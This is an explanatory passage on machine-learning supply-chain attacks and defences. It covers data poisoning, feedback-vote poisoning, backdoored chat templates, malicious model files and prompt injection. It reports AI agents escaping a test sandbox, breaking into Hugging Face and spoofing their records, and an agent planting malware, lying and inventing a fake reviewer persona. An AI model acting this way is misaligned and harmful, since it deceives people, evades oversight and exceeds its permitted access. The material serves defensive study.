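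An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether comments on other people's web pages could do this. They simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive from which developers take much of their training text, and multiplied three probabilities:

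- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments planted there survived when software extracted the page's text.
- 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that remove foreign-language or low-quality text.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to post on a page has about a 0.13% chance of getting a document into the training data. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Their calculation assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments, so moderators and compulsory log-ins would raise the number of pages needed. Advertisements didn't work, because the archive doesn't collect their text.

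Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in Souly and colleagues' fixed-count study but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims planted to change a model's opinions. Rewriting all web text might therefore stop the exact attack used in that study but leave a developer exposed to a more natural-sounding one.

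The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size on how well poisoning persists. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, and found that larger models lost more of this bias during clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models. The results may differ because a mild preference that affects many answers is easier to train away than a response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. The models in both studies were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend is a safe guide to how those would behave.

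### Poisoning through user feedback

An attacker who can give a model feedback doesn't need to plant anything on the web. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to produce racist tweets, causing a public outcry. Raff and colleagues leave Tay out of their case studies because people carried out the attack by hand, without machine learning. That makes the case more important for a threat model, because anyone with a Twitter account could take part. Tay also learned while talking to the public, so Microsoft had no separate training stage at which staff could check the new data.

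Developers of current assistants more often collect users' ratings and train a later version on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access can exploit this. A language model's answers vary, so a user can write prompts that sometimes produce a false claim, then vote for the answers that contain it and against those that don't. After training on these votes, the model repeated the claim to other users. Hillel and colleagues used this method to insert invented facts and false financial news, and to make a model write less secure code. This was an experiment, not an attack on a public service, so it doesn't show how well a company's checks would work.

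The e-mail firm's report button gives spammers a similar opportunity. Suppose honest customers make 20,000 reports a week, and a spammer uses each of 40 accounts to mark 50 blocked messages as wanted. The spammer then supplies 2,000 of the 22,000 labels, or about 9%. If the firm uses at most five reports per account, the spammer's total falls to 200. The firm could also ignore new accounts and send an analyst any message whose reports come mostly from accounts that always agree with each other.

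### Hashes and delayed snapshots

A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file. With a secure method such as SHA-256, changing even one pixel changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If a collector publishes the hash of every picture beside its address, a developer can recalculate the hashes after downloading and discard any picture whose hash doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning if the collector calculated the hashes before the attacker changed the pictures.

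After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the collectors added such hashes to six datasets. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. Hashes protect users only if the download program checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset checked them.

Strict hash checking also discards a lot of harmless data. One dataset listed 3.3 million pictures in 2018, and 2.9 million of them were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized or compressed most of the others. A *perceptual hash* stays the same after small changes like these, but an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, much as advertisers can defeat average hashing.

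Hashes don't help against an edit timed to a snapshot, because the snapshot already contains the edit when its publisher calculates the hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, which makes the timing hard to predict, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about 90% of malicious edits within a day. The web as a whole has no trusted original to compare with and no team of editors to make corrections.

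### Signatures and provenance records

An intruder who can change both a file and its published hash can make them match again. A *digital signature* prevents this because creating one requires a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Raff and colleagues, who rated poisoning as unrealistic for most companies in 2023, recommend signing each example together with its label.

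The e-mail firm has to sign each message and its label as one unit, so that any swap makes the signature invalid. If it signed them separately, an intruder could take the signed label "wanted" from a newsletter and attach it to a scam, and both signatures would still be valid. The firm must also keep the secret key away from the storage system, or an intruder there could sign altered pairs.

A signature proves that data hasn't changed since someone signed it. It doesn't prove that the data was honest at that moment.

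| What the attacker does | Would a hash or signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Replaces a picture after the collector has hashed it | Yes, if the developer checks |
| Changes labels in the firm's storage after signing | Yes |
| Edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | No |
| Posts a comment before the archive collects the page | No |
| Enters false labels as an employee | No |
| Marks a scam as wanted as a customer | No |

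Signing still makes the attacker's work harder. Raff and colleagues point out that the attacker can no longer alter old examples and must either submit misleading content that receives a correct label or get a job as a labeller. If three labellers vote on each message's label, one dishonest labeller can't change a label the other two agree on.

A *provenance record* helps with dishonest data by showing where each example came from. For every report, the e-mail firm could record the account, the time, any analyst who reviewed it and the model versions trained on it. The firm can't tell from the record which reports are false, but once it discovers a fraudulent account, it can find everything that account submitted and every model trained on those reports. The firm should sign these records, since an intruder who can edit them can hide the account.

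*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. The engineer on duty can restore last week's model in minutes, but this helps only if the firm trained that model before the poisoning began. If a spammer started sending false reports a month ago, last week's model is poisoned too. And if those reports stay in storage, the next weekly training job will use them again. The firm has to use the provenance records to find the first false report, restore a model trained before that date, delete the spammer's reports and retrain on the rest. This takes a few hours for a small filter. If the poison is in the downloaded text model, the firm has no training data to clean and must find another model.

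## Attacks through model files, software libraries and model hubs

The text model that the e-mail firm downloads can harm the firm before classifying any messages, because some of its files may contain code that runs as soon as an engineer loads the model. An attacker who adds code to these files can read whatever the engineer can read, including customers' mail, while the model still classifies messages correctly.

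Running the attacker's code is therefore a different harm from altering the model's outputs, because the code usually has all the permissions of the person or program that loads the model. The surrounding system limits the damage an altered output can do, as with the three versions of the analysts' assistant.

| What the firm downloads | Can it run the attacker's code? | Can it alter the model's outputs? |
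|---|---|---|
| Model file in pickle format | Yes, on loading | Yes |
| Loader code supplied with a model | Yes, if the user runs it | Yes |
| Software library | Yes, on installation or use | Yes |
| Chat template | Only through a flaw in the software that processes it | Yes, by adding text to the input |
| Parameters alone | No | Yes, through a backdoor |
| Dataset | Only through loader code or a flaw in the software that reads it | Yes, through training |

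### Model files that run code

To save a model, a program turns the objects in its memory into a file, a process called *serialisation*. Many Python programs use a format named pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and some of these instructions call Python functions by name. An ordinary model file calls functions that create the arrays of parameters. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file, even if nobody uses the model.

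Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such files, which the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub. Their code opened a *reverse shell*, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer from elsewhere. Judging by screenshots of the pages, the files had been online for more than eight months.

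Hugging Face, the company that runs the hub, checks uploads with a tool called Picklescan, which missed both files. The attacker had put a broken instruction after the malicious one. Python runs the instructions in order, so it ran the malicious code before it reached the broken one. Picklescan reported an error there but didn't report the dangerous function. The files also used an unusual type of compression that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, couldn't open by default. This probably helped them escape the scan, but it also made them less likely to infect anyone. ReversingLabs thought the files looked like a test of a new method. Hugging Face removed them and improved Picklescan.

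### Loader code and a compromised library

Some models have a design that standard libraries can't load, so their makers supply Python files that build the model. Hugging Face's main library runs these files only if the user switches on the `trust_remote_code` option, but users can also run them by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI repository whose loader, run this way, installed password-stealing software. Loader code has the same access as the user's other programs, even if the model's parameters are stored in a safe format.

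Software libraries bring in code from people the user may never have heard of. In December 2022 an attacker reached PyTorch users without changing PyTorch itself. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions released every day, needed a package called torchtriton that the developers kept on their own server. The attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Python's package installer gave the public index priority, so it installed the attacker's package. Security engineers call this *dependency confusion*.

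PyTorch's developers warned everyone who had used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The malicious torchtriton package collected system settings, private login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, then sent them out disguised as domain name lookups. The stable releases didn't depend on torchtriton, so their users were not affected. The developers renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder under the new name on the public index.

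The package stole files, which did not require changing any predictions. If the e-mail firm's weekly training job had used that nightly build and loaded the package, the new filter could have passed its accuracy test while the attacker received the firm's login keys.

### A genuine model with an altered wrapper

A *wrapper* is the code and settings that prepare a model's input or handle its output. One example is the *chat template*, which turns a conversation into the single sequence of text that a language model reads. GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the parameters. Other formats usually store it in a separate file.

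Chat templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language that supports conditions. An attacker can add a rule that inserts an instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. The chat window doesn't show the inserted text, and the model's parameters remain as published.

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this attack in July 2025. A follow-up, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026), tested it on 18 models and four programs that run them. The attacker doesn't need access to training or a flaw in the victim's software, only a way to distribute the altered file. Fogel adds that the template takes effect after any checks on the user's input, so those checks don't cover the inserted instruction.

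Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* uses a similar threat model, in which the file is otherwise legitimate, works properly and circulates widely. Testing the model without its template would not reveal the backdoor, and testing it with the template could also miss the backdoor if the inputs didn't include the trigger phrase, as with any backdoor.

Whether a template can run code depends on the software that processes it. Versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72 let a malicious template run Python code when a user loaded the model. The software company JFrog calls this the only publicly known case for GGUF files. A template that can't run code may still get the same result by inserting an instruction for an agent to run a command. This works only if the model follows the instruction and has permission to run commands.

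Another attack exploits model compression. GGUF files often store *quantised* parameters, which are rounded to take up less space. Researchers have trained models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after a user converts them to GGUF. The rest of the file can be genuine, because the attacker has chosen parameters that become harmful when rounded. Tests on the full-precision model alone will miss the attack, so the converted file has to be tested.

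### The scan of November 2026

Attackers have used altered templates outside the laboratory. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the malspark site, describes a 26 November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of people affected could be much lower, because one person may download a model several times and loading these files did no harm by itself.

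The account Mir2k published two of the models and advertised them as "uncensored". Its attack combined a hidden program with an altered template:

1. The attacker attached a Windows program to the end of each GGUF file, after the parameters. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed at the start of the file and ignores anything after them.
2. On 26 November, after people had begun downloading the models, the attacker changed the chat templates. The new templates told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language.
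3. If a user copied that line into PowerShell, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It also used idle computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The other account, timdedid, targeted agents and published three identical models. If the user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup reports 1,946 downloads for the two Mir2k models and 482 for the three from timdedid. Researchers couldn't recover the script, so nobody has established what it would have done.

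Published reports differ on when Mir2k uploaded its models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives 22 and 24 November. ThreatRoundup also says the account created its repositories on 22 November. A Japanese report, HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, gives 14 and 16 November. Düzgün says only that the attacker switched on the template "days later". All of them date the template change to 26 November, so a check of the template at upload would have found nothing wrong.

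Hugging Face later disabled all five repositories. By then the download count had reached 2,807, and Faisal reported that a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

### What so low a rate shows

Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 655,000, but most of those repositories contain no GGUF files. Faisal reports that 226,310 do, which makes the rate among these about one in 45,000. The result suggests that this combination of methods was rare on the hub that day, though it doesn't measure the share of all models that are malicious.

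One reason is that the scan counted only models that were still online. Suppose attackers uploaded one malicious model every day and Hugging Face removed each after five days. A scan on any day would find about five, although attackers would upload 365 in a year.

The scan would also miss a backdoor in a model's parameters, such as one planted through poisoned training examples. The five models had suspicious templates, and two of them also had extra data at the end of the file, but a backdoor in the parameters would leave neither sign.

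The security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). The affected models made up about 1.3% of the total, thousands of times the rate in Düzgün's scan. But a suspicious file isn't necessarily an attack, so this figure can't be taken as the share of malicious models either.

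Parts of the hub other than model files need their own checks. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found at least 3,501 malicious *Spaces*, which are applications and demonstrations hosted on Hugging Face. Most of the activity took place on 29 and 30 November, just after the scan. The pages led visitors to password-stealing software on other sites, so even a perfect scan of model files would have missed them.

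The e-mail firm shouldn't treat one in 655,000 as its own risk. An engineer who downloads a well-known model from its maker's account faces a different risk from someone who tries "uncensored" models from new accounts. Download counts matter too, because one popular malicious repository can reach more people than thousands that are rarely downloaded.

### A dataset that ran code at Hugging Face

In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face by uploading datasets. The company's servers open each dataset to show visitors a preview of its contents. The programs that do this, called workers, therefore process files from strangers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following path:

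1. On 10 July, the attackers found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The accounts had permission to upload files.
2. On 11 July, they published a dataset in HDF5, a format for numerical data in which one file can refer to data stored in another. Their file referred to the worker's own settings, which included passwords and access tokens. The worker read these and returned them as the first rows of the dataset.
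3. They put a Jinja2 expression in a dataset's description of where its data was stored. The worker's software processed the expression without restrictions, which let it run an operating-system command.
4. They used this flaw to install a control program that fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds. They ran code on 41 workers.
5. They used the workers' access tokens to take full control of a server and obtain credentials for other internal systems, including private code repositories.

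The attackers went from running code on one worker to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Early descriptions of the attack did not clearly distinguish reading files from running code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, referred to two ways of running code. According to the company's later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the HDF5 dataset only returned the contents of files, and OpenAI agrees. A defence that only stopped datasets from running code would therefore have left the worker's passwords exposed.

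The datasets in the Hugging Face attack caused damage when the workers opened them, so the attackers did not need to make a model predict wrongly or poison anyone's training.

The attackers changed a private code repository and proposed an edit that triggered automated tests, but the edit never reached a released product. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software packages were clean. If the attackers had altered a popular model or library, everyone who downloaded it would have been at risk.

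### Who was responsible

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but didn't know which model the system used or who ran it. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had been testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but from 8 July they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages.

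The two companies connected the incidents by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while investigating and responding to the incident, and had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These matches are much stronger evidence for the attribution than the style of the attack would be.

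OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it never intended to release. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had released, played a smaller part, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, but it ran the tests and chose the safeguards. It had also discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory. It made some fixes and resumed the tests two days later.

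OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate at its premises for a total of six days. Two work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 took part in the attack.

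Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. OpenAI says the agents expected Hugging Face to hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. In a post about the independent investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to noze, the agents wanted to understand how that program worked.

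OpenAI requested the independent report and restricted it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so the investigators couldn't assume that the agents' records were accurate.

A list of likely attackers on Hugging Face might have included criminals and competitors but not another company's safety test. The attack route was easier to foresee than the attacker, because an engineer could have asked what a hostile dataset might make a worker do without knowing who would upload it.

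### Safer formats and scanners

*Safetensors* is a model format that stores arrays of numbers and a description of each array. It has no instructions for calling functions, so loading a file doesn't run code from it. Düzgün points out that the standard loader also rejects a file with anything after the last array. This check would have stopped Mir2k's method of hiding a program. But the format doesn't protect users from loader code or chat templates in other files, or from a backdoor in the numbers.

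Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch's standard loading function has also restricted pickle-based files, by default accepting only a limited set of functions and data types. Users can turn the restriction off to load older files, and an attacker may try to persuade them to do so.

Scanners check a file for known signs of an attack without running it. They can catch a simple malicious pickle file, but attackers can design files to avoid detection, as with the broken instruction. Altered templates are harder to recognise because they use Jinja2 as its designers intended. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says such templates pass all of Hugging Face's standard checks. Antivirus programs also missed the Mir2k files. In one file, the attacker had compressed the hidden program, which removed the patterns antivirus software looks for.

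Düzgün has released a scanner, gguf-radar, that checks templates and looks for data after the parameters. It can also rebuild a file without the hidden material. The tool should help against copies of the November attacks, but the rebuilt file keeps the original parameters, including any backdoor in them.

False alarms are another difficulty when attacks are rare. Suppose a scanner checks 3.27 million repositories, detects all five malicious models and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 3,270 false alarms, or roughly 650 for each real attack. Someone would have to examine them all, and repeat the work when a publisher changed a template.

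### Pinned versions, signatures and inventories

*Pinning* a component means specifying the exact version a system may use, preferably by its hash. Anyone who pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would have kept the harmless template, although the file would still have contained the hidden program. If users had pinned torchtriton by the hash of the genuine package, the installer would have rejected the attacker's version.

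Requesting a file by name alone gives much less protection than requesting it by hash. During the July incident, an agent made OpenAI's Artifactory service store a malicious *container image*, a packaged program with everything it needs to run, under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine had run it. A machine that requested the trusted image by its hash should have rejected the substitute.

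Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version was malicious from the start. It can also keep software with a known flaw in use, like the outdated video software that Microsoft's red team exploited. The e-mail firm therefore has to review its pinned versions regularly and test updates before accepting them.

Publishers can also sign a model by signing a list of its files' hashes. The list has to include the template, the settings and any loader code. If the signature covered only the parameters, an attacker could alter the other files without invalidating it.

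As with training data, a valid signature doesn't show that the files were harmless when they were signed. Mir2k could have signed its own models, so users still have to decide whose signatures to trust. Attackers may also steal a signing key. OpenAI's agents obtained one for Artifactory and used it to create administrator credentials that the service accepted as genuine.

A *component inventory*, often called a software bill of materials, lists everything in a system with its version, source and hash. For a machine learning system, it should include models, datasets and templates as well as libraries. An inventory helps an organisation find out whether an attack has affected it, but doesn't stop the attack. When Düzgün named the five models, a company with a complete inventory could have searched the inventory instead of every computer.

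An inventory can leave out components or the details needed to identify them. One that listed PyTorch but not the packages PyTorch installs would have omitted torchtriton. If it listed torchtriton without a source or hash, the company couldn't have used it to tell which of the two packages it had. An inventory may also omit a model that an engineer downloaded to a laptop for a quick test.

These measures would have done little to protect Hugging Face's workers, which have to open datasets from strangers. They needed better isolation, with fewer passwords and tokens accessible to the software that read the files. After the attack, the company closed the attack routes through its dataset software, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the controls on its servers.

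The e-mail firm can apply the same principle by first opening its downloaded text model's files on a separate machine that holds no customer mail or passwords and has no outgoing network connection. An engineer can convert the parameters to safetensors there, read any template or loader code, and record the hash of each approved file. Malicious code on that machine could steal little, but a backdoor in the parameters would survive the conversion.

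## Attacks on the people who build and use the system

A separate machine for opening downloaded models protects the e-mail firm only if its engineers use it. An engineer in a hurry may follow the instructions on a model's page and run a file on their own laptop. In *social engineering*, an attacker deceives a person into revealing information, doing something unsafe or granting access. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) describes two common forms. In *pretexting*, the attacker impersonates someone the victim would trust. In a *quid pro quo* attack, the attacker promises the victim something in exchange for data.

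### Who an attacker might deceive

The e-mail firm depends on people inside and outside the company, and each of them can do something that an attacker can't do directly.

| Person | Possible deception | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer choosing a model | A fake copy of a well-known model | Code running on the developer's machine, or a model with a backdoor in use |
| Maintainer of a software library | A useful change with malware hidden in it | Code on the machines that install the next release |
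| Labeller | A forged instruction about what counts as spam | False labels in the training data |
| Analyst | A scam that resembles a genuine invoice | Delivery of the message and a false training label |
| Help-desk worker | A call from a supposed employee who has lost a password | A working account |
| User | A page that imitates a trusted site | The user's password |

The value of a stolen account depends on what its owner has access to. If an attacker tricks the help desk into resetting the password of the engineer on duty, they can change the filter's score limits without knowing anything about machine learning.

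### The fake Privacy Filter

The fake OpenAI repository with the password-stealing loader imitated Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI released in April 2026 to find and remove personal information in text. HiddenLayer found the copy on Hugging Face on 7 May, with the same model name but under an account called Open-OSS. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's PDF. The main difference was that the instructions told users to run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

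The loader first ran decoy code that created a dummy model and printed fake training messages. A function whose name suggested an integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed the password stealer, which also took login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the hidden step failed without an error message. The attacker could change the command without touching the repository, so pinning the repository by its hash would not have stopped the loader from downloading a changed command.

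The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names made up of either a first name and surname followed by three digits or an adjective and noun followed by four digits. The names are good evidence that the likes were fake, but HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads.

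TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers. The download count doesn't support that claim, because it was probably inflated and the malware could do harm only after a user ran one of the files on Windows.

The attacker forged several signals that people use to judge a model. Copying the description took almost no effort, and the PDF link led to a genuine OpenAI document. The fake likes and downloads probably helped the repository climb the trending list, where people who weren't looking for it could find it. The decoy code was meant to fool more careful visitors, who might open the loader and read only the beginning.

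The account name was the most reliable warning on the page, because the attacker couldn't publish from OpenAI's own account without breaking into it. But "Open-OSS" could pass for the name of an OpenAI open-source project. HiddenLayer also found nearly identical loaders in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. Some of these repositories were named after popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

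### Attacks that must fool a classifier and a person

Like the fake repository, a phishing page has to deceive people, but it often has to get past a classifier first. Lei and colleagues did this by changing a page's code while keeping its appearance. Many real attackers make visible changes, which could make victims suspicious. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people still fall for such pages.

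The researchers trained a phishing detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept examples that evaded the detector. They also used 28 real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector in 2022.

They recruited 470 people in the United States and divided them into two groups of 235. Everyone saw screenshots of 15 web pages, each from a different well-known brand, and rated how legitimate each page looked. Seven of the pages were legitimate in both groups. The first group's other eight were ordinary phishing pages. The second group's other eight were four altered pages, one of each type, and four real phishing pages that had evaded the commercial detector.

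| Phishing pages shown | Share that participants recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 51% |
| Pages with added typing errors | 85% |
| Pages with extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56%, depending on the change |
| Real pages that evaded the commercial detector | 63% |

Participants recognised 86% of the legitimate pages in the first group and 88% in the second. Typing errors made phishing pages much easier to recognise, but the other three alterations made no statistically significant difference.

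An attacker's chance of success is the chance of evading the detector multiplied by the chance of then deceiving the person. Suppose each page goes to one person, and people judge the pages that get past the detector as they judged those in the study. Of 1,000 ordinary phishing pages, the detector would let through about 20, and people would trust about 10 of those. If adding typing errors got all 1,000 pages past the detector, people would trust about 150. A less noticeable alteration that evaded the detector equally well would deceive 440 to 500 people. An alteration can therefore help the attacker even if most people notice it, though one they overlook helps much more.

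The size of a change was a poor guide to whether people noticed it. A new background alters far more of the image than a few misspelt words do, but only three of the 89 explanations analysed for pages with a new background mentioned it. Participants who recognised these pages as phishing usually gave other reasons.

People who said they sometimes or frequently visited a brand's site were slightly more likely to misjudge its pages. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence was the cause.

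The recognition rates may be higher than they would be in everyday life, because the researchers told participants to look for phishing and more than half the pages were fake. But seeing the web address, which the screenshots left out, might have helped some people. The real pages imitated only eight of the 15 brands, so part of the difference between 63% and 51% could come from the choice of brands.

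Later studies describe more ways to get past the classifier. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that simple visible changes can defeat detectors that identify a brand by its logo. Removing the logo is enough, because the detector then can't tell which brand the page imitates. *PhishAgent* (2024) tested phishing pages that contained instructions for a language-model detector, and its own detector withstood these attacks fairly well. An instruction in a page's code can target the detector without changing what the victim sees.

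*Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) describes a phishing detector that examines how the parts of a page fit together. Changes to the page's code reduced the detector's performance on one dataset, but it remained robust overall. According to the paper, this is because attackers can't easily change the page's structure without spoiling its appearance or making it harder to use. Such a defence exploits the attacker's need to deceive a person as well as the detector.

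### A test agent and an open-source maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project, who decides which changes enter its code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could break into a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

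The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding recounts in *UK Cyber Test* that Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the test and happened to find an unrelated project. It wrongly concluded that a computer in the simulated network would install the project's next release. It submitted a *pull request* (a proposed change) to the project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The change looked like a bug fix but contained code that downloaded malware.

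Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to improve, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent replied that its change was harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of an engineer, Lena Brandt, to say that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would seem independent.

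The agent also edited its earlier posts to look innocent and sent e-mails to the maintainers under invented names. In a related project, it hid instructions for the developer's programming agent.

A Reuters report, published by NDTV as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, says the two accounts made Demir doubt his judgement. He tested the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help check it, then stood by his warning. The maintainer agreed that the change contained malware and rejected it.

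According to AISI's summary, a human maintainer caught the code, but Reuters and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) report that Demir raised the alarm first. He had no assigned role in the project's review process and came across the change while trying to improve his CV, so a project can't count on someone like him to catch the next attack.

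AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the test conditions differed from ordinary use. Gooding adds that in the two most serious runs, the prompt mistakenly prohibited the intended way into the network. AISI can't yet estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere and is unsure how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. The incident shows that a current model can invent supporters for a false claim and adapt its story when someone objects, without being told to deceive anyone.

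### The limits of human review

AISI concluded that in several cases the attack failed because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably stop a more capable agent. Human vigilance is limited, and an attacker can deliberately exhaust it.

Suppose the e-mail firm's four analysts each spend seven hours a day on held messages. If 600 messages arrive, they have 2.8 minutes for each. An attacker then sends 3,000 more, worded so that the filter gives them uncertain scores. The analysts now have 28 seconds per message. If they keep their old speed, 3,000 messages are still unread at the end of the day. The firm must either deliver those messages without review or delay its customers' mail, and an attacker might want either result.

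Open-source maintainers face the same problem with proposed changes to their code. Gooding expects that projects with overworked maintainers may struggle if agents repeat the July attack across many projects at once. This is still a prediction because the AISI incident involved only a few targets, but agents could greatly reduce the work of writing convincing messages and running fake accounts.

Reviewers may also rely too much on a computer's output, a tendency called *automation bias*. Suppose the e-mail firm's filter misses 5% of scams, and an analyst working alone would miss 20%. If their errors were independent, 1% of scams would get past both. But if the analyst sees the filter's low score first and therefore accepts 80% of the scams the filter missed, 4% get past both. The firm could reduce this effect by asking analysts to record their own decision before they see the score.

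An AI assistant can still help a reviewer, as Claude helped Demir. But the hidden instructions aimed at the developer's programming agent could have made another assistant act against its user, so a reviewer's assistant needs the same narrow permissions as the e-mail analysts' assistant.

### Is prompt injection social engineering?

The agent in the AISI test used both false identities and hidden instructions, so it attacked people and software in the same campaign. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. EchoLeak fits this description because its instructions looked like an ordinary business request.

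Attacks on people and attacks on models are alike in that the attacker gets the target to misuse access it already has. Some deceptions can work on both. *When Bots Take the Bait* warns that web-browsing agents may treat fake forms, pop-ups and confirmation messages as genuine, much as people do.

The Decoder nevertheless calls OpenAI's comparison with scams and social engineering misleading, and people and models do receive instructions differently. An employee can usually tell a manager's order from a stranger's letter, and can phone the manager if the letter seems odd. A language model receives both as text in one sequence. An attacker can also hide an instruction from people, as the AISI agent did in a GitHub comment that was invisible on the displayed page.

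*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested agents against scams with and without prompt injection. Adding injection raised GPT-5.4's rate on one measure of vulnerability from 18.1% to 68.8%. It lowered Opus 4.6's rate from 35.0% to 15.6%, which the paper attributes to the model becoming more defensive when it detected the injection. GPT-6 had the lowest rate of the base models against scams alone, 16.9%, but injection raised it to 42.5%.

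Injection also reduced most models' financial losses. Qwen3-8B's loss fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. According to the paper, agents either paid a small amount quickly or refused, so the scammer had less opportunity to lead them towards larger payments.

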